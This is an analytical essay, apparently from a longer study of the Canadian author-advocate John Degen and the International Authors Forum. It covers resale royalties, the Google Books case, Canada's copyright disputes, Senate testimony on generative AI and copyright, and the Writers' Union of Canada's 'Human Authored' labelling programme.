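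The resale right has strong support among governments. Senegal and Congo asked the committee to put it on the agenda, and the European Union (2023), whose law has included the right for more than a decade, backed them. So did the Central European and Baltic group, in a statement published by WIPO. Mexico's Supreme Court has upheld that country's resale right, a decision the International Authors Forum welcomed. Dealers and auction houses are the obvious opponents, since they would have to handle the royalty and might lose sales to cities without one. The risk of losing sales is as much an argument for a common international rule as against the right itself. A better objection is that most of the money goes to artists whose work already resells at high prices. Degen contributed by hosting an online discussion of the right for the International Authors Forum in March 2021.

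The IAF has recently explored the same idea for used books. At the 47th session, in December 2025, it held an event on a "book resale royalty" with ALCS, La Sofia (a French collecting society) and others, according to Barone's *IAF side event on Book Resale Royalty*. La Sofia presented a survey of France's fast-growing second-hand market. Fitzgerald moderated. The International Publishers Association's *SCCR 47 blog day 3* does not list Degen among the speakers it names.

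This is the hardest of the IAF's causes to defend. Buyers can currently resell a book without owing the author anything, so a royalty would need a new law. The comparison with painting is also weak, because a painting can multiply in value after the artist sells it, while a used paperback usually costs less than a new one. The case for a royalty depends on used copies replacing new sales, which is plausible when a website offers both side by side. But 3% of a $6 paperback is 18 cents, and tracing the author of each book in a charity shop would cost more than that. Large online sellers could instead pay a collecting society, which would divide the money among authors. This might work, but readers and booksellers would probably bear the cost.

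### The Google Books case

In April 2014, four months after it became public, the International Authors Forum (2014) filed a brief in a major copyright case that the Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, had brought against Google. Google had scanned millions of library books, many still in copyright, without asking their authors. Users could search the full text but saw only short extracts from the protected books. The brief asked the appeals court to reverse a federal judge's ruling that the scanning was fair use, the broader American counterpart of fair dealing.

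In its brief, the IAF argued mainly that copyright protects each book individually. The judge had weighed the benefits of the whole collection, and the IAF thought this rewarded Google for copying so much. It asked whether a prolific file-sharer should have a better defence than someone who shared a single file. It also noted that Google already ran a programme in which publishers and authors could enrol their books. It argued that researchers could still search millions of other books if Google removed the protected ones it had scanned without consent.

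The point about choice is good, and Degen shares the IAF's view. The comparison with file-sharing is much weaker, because a file-sharer hands over the entire book, while Google showed a few lines. A smaller collection would also have hindered scholars more than was acknowledged in the brief, since someone tracing a phrase through twentieth-century novels needs precisely the books that are still in copyright.

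In October 2015 the appeals court ruled against the authors, holding that the search tool served a different purpose from the books and that the extracts did not replace them. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in April 2016.

### Bringing the IAF into the Canadian dispute

In March 2017 the IAF's annual meeting in London passed a special resolution asking Canada to repair its copyright law immediately. Alcott's *IAF Calls on Canada to Protect Its Cultural Workers by Repairing Copyright* quotes Degen, as chair, saying that authors' incomes were "in a steep dive". He also described a case his Union had just dealt with, in which scholars at one university had scanned whole books still on sale and put them on a public website. He blamed the education sector's copying guidelines for such confusion, but those guidelines never allowed the copying of whole books, so the scholars had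 ignored them.

A year later, on 7 March 2018, the IAF wrote to Dan Ruimy, the member of Parliament who chaired the committee reviewing the Copyright Act. Quill & Quire reported that 63 writers' organisations had signed the letter, which was sent about seven weeks before Degen testified to the committee for the Union. Degen chaired the IAF while leading the Union it was supporting. Such overlap is ordinary in a federation, but the signatures are better evidence of solidarity than of 63 separate judgements about Canadian law. When the Authors Guild (2018) explained why it had signed, it relied on Access Copyright's own figures, which showed payments falling from about $30.6 million in 2012 to an estimated $5 million in 2017.

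The IAF recommended that Canada learn from "extended licensing agreements" in other countries (Alcott, 2018, *IAF calls on Canadian Parliament to work with authors*). In the usual form of extended licensing, a collective can license the work of authors who never joined it, unless they opt out. Schools get a simple licence, and non-members can still be paid. But four years earlier, the IAF had told an American court that Google should not use a book until its copyright owner had agreed.

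## Generative AI: permission, payment and labels, 2023 to 2026

The IAF objected to Google's scanning because Google had not asked the authors. Developers of generative AI, software that writes text or makes images on request, have also copied books in bulk without asking. Writers have more to fear from generative AI because a chatbot can produce text that people read instead of books, whereas Google's search tool pointed readers towards books.

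### How books end up in AI models

To build a language model, a developer first copies an enormous amount of text, including web pages, articles and books. Software splits the text into short pieces, and the model predicts each piece from the ones before it. The software adjusts the model's numerical settings to reduce errors. Developers have taken some of the books from pirate sites, bought and scanned print copies, and paid publishers for files. The finished model does not store the books as files, though it can sometimes reproduce passages.

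In Canada, copying a whole novel to train an AI model requires either permission or a copyright exception. A developer can argue that training is fair dealing for research. The Supreme Court of Canada interprets research broadly, and it can include commercial research. The developer can also argue that the copying took place in another country. Writers can reply that developers copied entire books, for profit, to make a competing product, and that all of this counts against fairness.

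No Canadian court has settled the matter. News organisations including *The Globe and Mail* and CBC/Radio-Canada sued OpenAI in Ontario in 2024 and were still waiting for a verdict in June 2026, according to The Canadian Press' *News, cultural groups want clarity on copyright* (2026).

The federal government consulted the public on copyright and generative AI from October 2023 to January 2024. Google argued that existing law already exempts AI training, but still wanted an explicit exemption. Cohere, a Canadian developer, also wanted the law to make clear that training does not infringe copyright. Creators and publishers asked the government to act on the unlicensed use of their work. Each side believes the law favours it but wants Ottawa to confirm this, which suggests that neither is sure of winning in court.

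The exemption that developers want, usually called a text and data mining exception, would let computers copy protected works for analysis, possibly including AI training, without permission or payment. In the Union's January 2026 bulletin for members, *Industry News*, Degen (2026) relayed media reports that American technology firms were lobbying Washington to press Canada for such an exception in trade talks. He pointed out that Canada keeps a cultural exception in those talks. The bulletin also covered an American campaign with the slogan "Stealing Isn't Innovation", and Degen wrote that the Union had been giving Ottawa a similar message for years.

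### The three demands

On 22 April 2026, Degen set out his position before the Senate committee on transport and communications, which was studying AI. He spoke as vice-president of the Coalition for the Diversity of Cultural Expressions, which represents more than 50 Canadian cultural organisations, including book publishers and music companies. Its executive director, Marie-Julie Desrochers, appeared with him. Degen summed up the coalition's demands in the acronym ART, for authorization, remuneration and transparency.

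Degen said the Copyright Act already requires "industrial users" to get the owner's permission before using a work, so he did not want a new consent mechanism. Instead, he wanted the government to reaffirm that the Act works on an opt-in basis and state that it would not change this with "an ill-conceived text and data mining exception".

That is a reasonable account of the general rule, but it leaves out fair dealing, which the whole legal dispute depends on. An AI developer could rely on fair dealing's research purpose, as universities did, even if Parliament never passes a new exception. Degen's case is better here than it was against the schools, because a company building a commercial product is much further from a student's private study than a teacher handing out a short story is.

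On payment, he told the senators that Canada was "at the dawn of a new licensing market" and asked them not to disrupt it. He said licences should be voluntary, and either individual or collective. According to the Senate committee's transcript, Patrick Rogers, who heads the record companies' association Music Canada, explained more fully the alternative of a compulsory licence, under which a public body sets the price and the owner cannot refuse. Rogers said this lowers prices, and that an owner who can hold out can bargain for better terms, as some famous bands did when iTunes opened.

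Degen's preference for voluntary licences fits the view he took against McOrmond in 2007, that being asked matters as well as being paid. It is less clear whether such licences would make writers better off. Rogers reported recent agreements between music companies and AI developers, which is good evidence that voluntary licences are possible. But a major record label has far more bargaining power than a poet with two slim collections, because it controls a huge catalogue that developers badly want. A developer that wanted 100,000 books would also have to deal with tens of thousands of authors or their publishers. Collective licences would avoid most of that work, so they are probably the only form of voluntary licensing that would pay most of Degen's members anything.

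On transparency, Degen wanted developers to disclose their training data, document their sources and explain how their models work. He also wanted clear labels on any AI-generated material released to the public. Disclosure matters because a writer who does not know that a company copied her book cannot ask it for payment or sue. Desrochers told the senators that the European Union already requires a "sufficiently detailed" summary of training material, and that the European Parliament had backed a report proposing an itemised list of protected works.

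Degen dismissed the complaint that this is too hard for technology companies, saying that publishing had managed to label its own books "and it wasn't hard." The comparison is weak because an author labelling one book only has to remember how she wrote it, while a developer has to trace who owns an enormous number of documents. Listing only the books in a training collection would be much easier than listing everything in it, and would meet most of his members' needs.

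### Fake books, translators and scams

Senator Dawn Arnold asked Degen whether AI-generated books on Amazon were really a threat, since they are "usually garbage". He agreed about the quality but said buyers cannot see it before they pay. A new book has only a short time to sell well. If a book that took five years to write starts to climb the rankings, an imitation with a similar cover and subject, made in an afternoon, may appear next to it. The Union's members send takedown requests, but the fakes reappear elsewhere. Degen said audiobooks have the same problem.

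He gave no figures for lost sales, so the size of the problem is unclear. The mechanism is plausible, though, because a fake that takes an afternoon to make can be worthwhile even if it fools only a small share of hurried shoppers. Copyright offers little help, since a book that covers the same subject in different words may copy nothing that the law protects. Labels and action by the shops would therefore do more than a requirement to license training data. In October 2026, Global News' *Library and Archives Canada cracking down on AI books amid copyright threats* reported that the national library had changed its policy on ISBNs, the numbers that identify books in the trade, to limit books created with AI. This may keep some fakes out of bookshops and library catalogues, but an e-book on Amazon does not need an ISBN.

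When Senator René Cormier asked whether AI might flatten language and erase regional cultures, Degen replied that this had already happened, and that translators and interpreters were among the first people whose work AI disrupted. Two examples support his point about jobs, though neither shows that language itself has become flatter. A 2024 survey by the Society of Authors, the British writers' union, found that more than a third of translators had lost work to generative AI (Euronews, 2025). Degen's January bulletin described the romance publisher Harlequin France ending contracts with dozens of translators, according to industry reports. A communications agency would produce first drafts with AI, and freelance proofreaders would polish them.

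Senator Paula Simons brought up scammers who email writers flattering invitations from invented book clubs and then ask for money. Degen said he sees these scams constantly and that the Union spends a lot of time teaching members to recognise them. He said "It should be illegal" and asked for someone to enforce the law. The second request is the useful one, since fraud is already illegal in Canada. He added that AI had so far brought scam emails, revenge porn and damage to elections rather than a cure for cancer, and called this "not a very good rollout".

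Simons also asked how writers could protect their names if a publisher uses AI to rewrite their stories under their bylines. Degen pointed to moral rights, which cover attribution and the integrity of a work under the Copyright Act. Authors keep these rights even when someone else owns the copyright, but they can waive them, and publishers often ask them to.

In the same answer, Degen estimated that more than 95% of authors in book publishing "want to have nothing to do with this technology" when they create their books. He cited no survey, and the figure seems too high if it covers every use of AI. In 2023 the Authors Guild found that 23% of the American writers it surveyed used generative AI in their writing process, though very few used it to produce text. Degen's estimate is much more plausible if he meant only the writing itself. He had earlier told the senators that technology could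 check his spelling and organise his drafts, "but I will not let it do the writing for me."

### Would strict rules leave Canadians out?

Michael Geist had testified to the same committee the day before. According to Simons, he warned that strict copyright rules on collecting training data could leave AI systems with mainstream American material and cause them to miss Canada's diversity, including its minority voices. She raised this with the other three witnesses, and Degen did not respond to it.

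Rogers rejected the premise because Canada produces many of the world's biggest music stars. That does not answer Geist's concern, because developers are unlikely to overlook the biggest stars. Desrochers replied more convincingly that AI companies had already used virtually all the available content, and she doubted that minority groups missing from AI output were in a hurry to be included for free. Margaret McGuffin of Music Publishers Canada agreed that biased data produces biased results, citing women producers, who she said account for only 6% of the songs people hear.

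Geist's argument is sound but incomplete. A developer will skip a small-press novel if arranging permission costs more than the novel is worth to the developer. Desrochers is probably right about older work, but her first reply does not cover books that Canadians have yet to write. A cheap collective licence would remove much of the difficulty, but it would still leave out writers who refuse to take part, and Degen wants developers to ask permission so that writers can refuse.

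### Ottawa's year of AI policy

Also in April, the House of Commons heritage committee published a report on AI and culture. It recommended that the government "establish a clear opt-in consent requirement" for using copyrighted works in AI training. Desrochers objected to the wording, though the recommendation seemed to be exactly what Degen's coalition wanted. She told the senators that Canadian law already requires consent, and that a call to establish the requirement implies it doesn't. Rogers read the recommendation more generously, as ordinary parliamentary language for the view that AI training is a copyright issue.

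The coalition had a tactical reason to be careful. Once the government opens the Copyright Act to add a consent rule, developers can lobby for an exception. Marc Miller, the culture minister, had said at a summit in Banff in March that he did not intend to reopen the Act and that creators should be paid when others use their work. Desrochers found this encouraging but not firm enough. The drawback of the coalition's approach is that a minister's statement does not bind a court. If judges decide that training is fair dealing, writers will wish Parliament had enacted the committee's recommendation.

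The national AI strategy came out in early June with $2.3 billion in new and expanded funding. Global News' *Canada's AI strategy doesn't mention copyright. Ottawa says 'stay tuned'* (2026) noted that the word "copyright" did not appear in the strategy's 50 pages, although the AI minister had promised the previous summer that it would address the subject. Desrochers and the head of News Media Canada, which represents news publishers, asked the government to rule out a broad text and data mining exception, as Australia had done. Desrochers argued that a clear statement would help a licensing market develop, since few companies will pay for something they expect to get free.

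The Union then petitioned Parliament. The House of Commons published the petition, e-7774, on 21 September as part of We're Better Than This, a campaign that British artists' groups had started. The petition calls for rules that would let creators know when a company has trained AI on their work, have a say beforehand and license the work for a fee. Degen said the aim was to make sure that "artists voices don't get drowned out" by the noise around AI investment. According to the Union's *Writers' Union Petitions Parliament for Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, the petition passed the threshold for a mandatory government response in just over 24 hours.

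That was quick, but the threshold is only 500 signatures and the Union has almost 3,000 members. The government does not have to reply until a member of Parliament presents the petition in the House, and it then has 45 days. It appears not to have replied by early December 2026.

In November the government appointed an advisory council on AI and culture. Canadian Heritage's *Ministers Miller and Solomon announce members of the Advisory Council* (2026) lists twelve people, including McGuffin, a representative of Quebec's French-language book publishers, a researcher from a video game company and a copyright scholar. Neither Degen nor anyone else from a writers' organisation is on the council, though publishers are represented and authors would have to divide any licence money with them. This may change, because the membership will rotate.

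### A novel with a label

While the government delayed, writers' organisations introduced their own labels for books. The Authors Guild launched a "Human Authored" mark in the United States in early 2025, and the Society of Authors brought a version to Britain in March 2026. Degen belongs to the British society, so he could use its scheme for *Seldom Seen Road*, a mystery set in Northern Ontario that Latitude 46 Publishing of Sudbury released in May 2026. He signed a legal declaration that he had not used generative AI to create the text. In his Substack post *What "Human Authored" Means… to Humans*, Degen (2026) wrote that he had dug the words from his own brain "like indeterminate remains from a shallow grave".

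He told the senators that the novel was one of the first books with this label "anywhere in the world". This was probably an exaggeration, since the American scheme had been open for more than a year by then. *Statement by Marie-Julie Desrochers and John Degen* (Desrochers and Degen, 2026), the prepared text of his remarks, has the narrower phrase "one of the first Canadian books".

The Union opened its own programme in late November 2026. Degen published it from his phone just before he boarded a flight to the Guadalajara book fair in Mexico. Six authors had registered by the time he landed, and nearly a hundred, about 3% of the membership, by the next morning. The older British scheme had more than 1,400 authors and 2,000 books after almost six months, according to *Human Authored* (Dillon, 2026).

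The Writers' Union of Canada's *Human Authored Program* requires a member to declare that she created the text alone, through her own "skill, labour, and judgment", and did not produce it by prompting an AI model. She may use AI for spelling and grammar checks, research, brainstorming, outlining and anything else that does not generate text. The programme accepts books published since 2020 and excludes co-written ones. A translator can register a translation, but the declaration does not cover the original. The Union's *Frequently Asked Questions* adds that the declaration covers only the words in an illustrated book, so a labelled book could have AI-made pictures. The author decides whether a book qualifies, without advice from the Union.

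The American rules are similar, but the Authors Guild also offers its *Human Authored* mark to non-members who verify their identity and pay $10 a title. The Canadian programme admits only the Union's members.

One of the first questions Degen received was how the Union would check that authors were honest. He replied in his newsletter that the declaration "is not about proof. It's about a promise", made by a writer to a reader. He had years of drafts to support his own claim but did not want to join a contest to prove he was human. He harshly criticized people who run other writers' books through AI detectors and publish the results. He wrote that many of their early targets were emerging authors of colour who had won prizes or contracts, but he named no cases.

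The publishing commentator Jane Friedman had raised related objections to the American mark in *My Concerns About the Authors Guild Human Authored Certification*. She expected it to lose value quickly and worried that authors would falsely accuse rivals. She had also argued, in discussing a science fiction award's ban on AI, that a rule without outside detection tools is not a real policy. Other critics thought AI-made books should carry the label instead. Degen largely agrees with these critics, and told the senators that he would "much prefer" labels on the AI side.

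*Should we label books as written by humans?* (Waring, 2026) recounts that earlier in 2026 the publisher Hachette withdrew Mia Ballard's horror novel *Shy Girl* from future publication over concerns that she had used AI. Ballard denied having used it herself. A Human Authored declaration would have added little more than a second denial, although a legal one. Detectors would not have settled the matter either, because they sometimes flag human writing as AI, and Degen is right that the Union should not rely on them.

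The label is more useful against the fake books he described to the Senate. Their makers are usually anonymous, and someone who has to join the Union and sign a legal document under a real name has much more to lose by lying. Shoppers can therefore be fairly confident that a book with the logo is not one of these fakes, but they can conclude almost nothing from its absence, since most human authors have not registered.

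The Union tells readers that the label means a human wrote the book "without the use of generative artificial intelligence", but under its rules a novelist who asked a chatbot for the plot and an outline could truthfully sign the declaration. Many readers would probably feel misled if they found out. Since the label depends entirely on trust, the Union would do better to print the narrower claim that no AI wrote the text.
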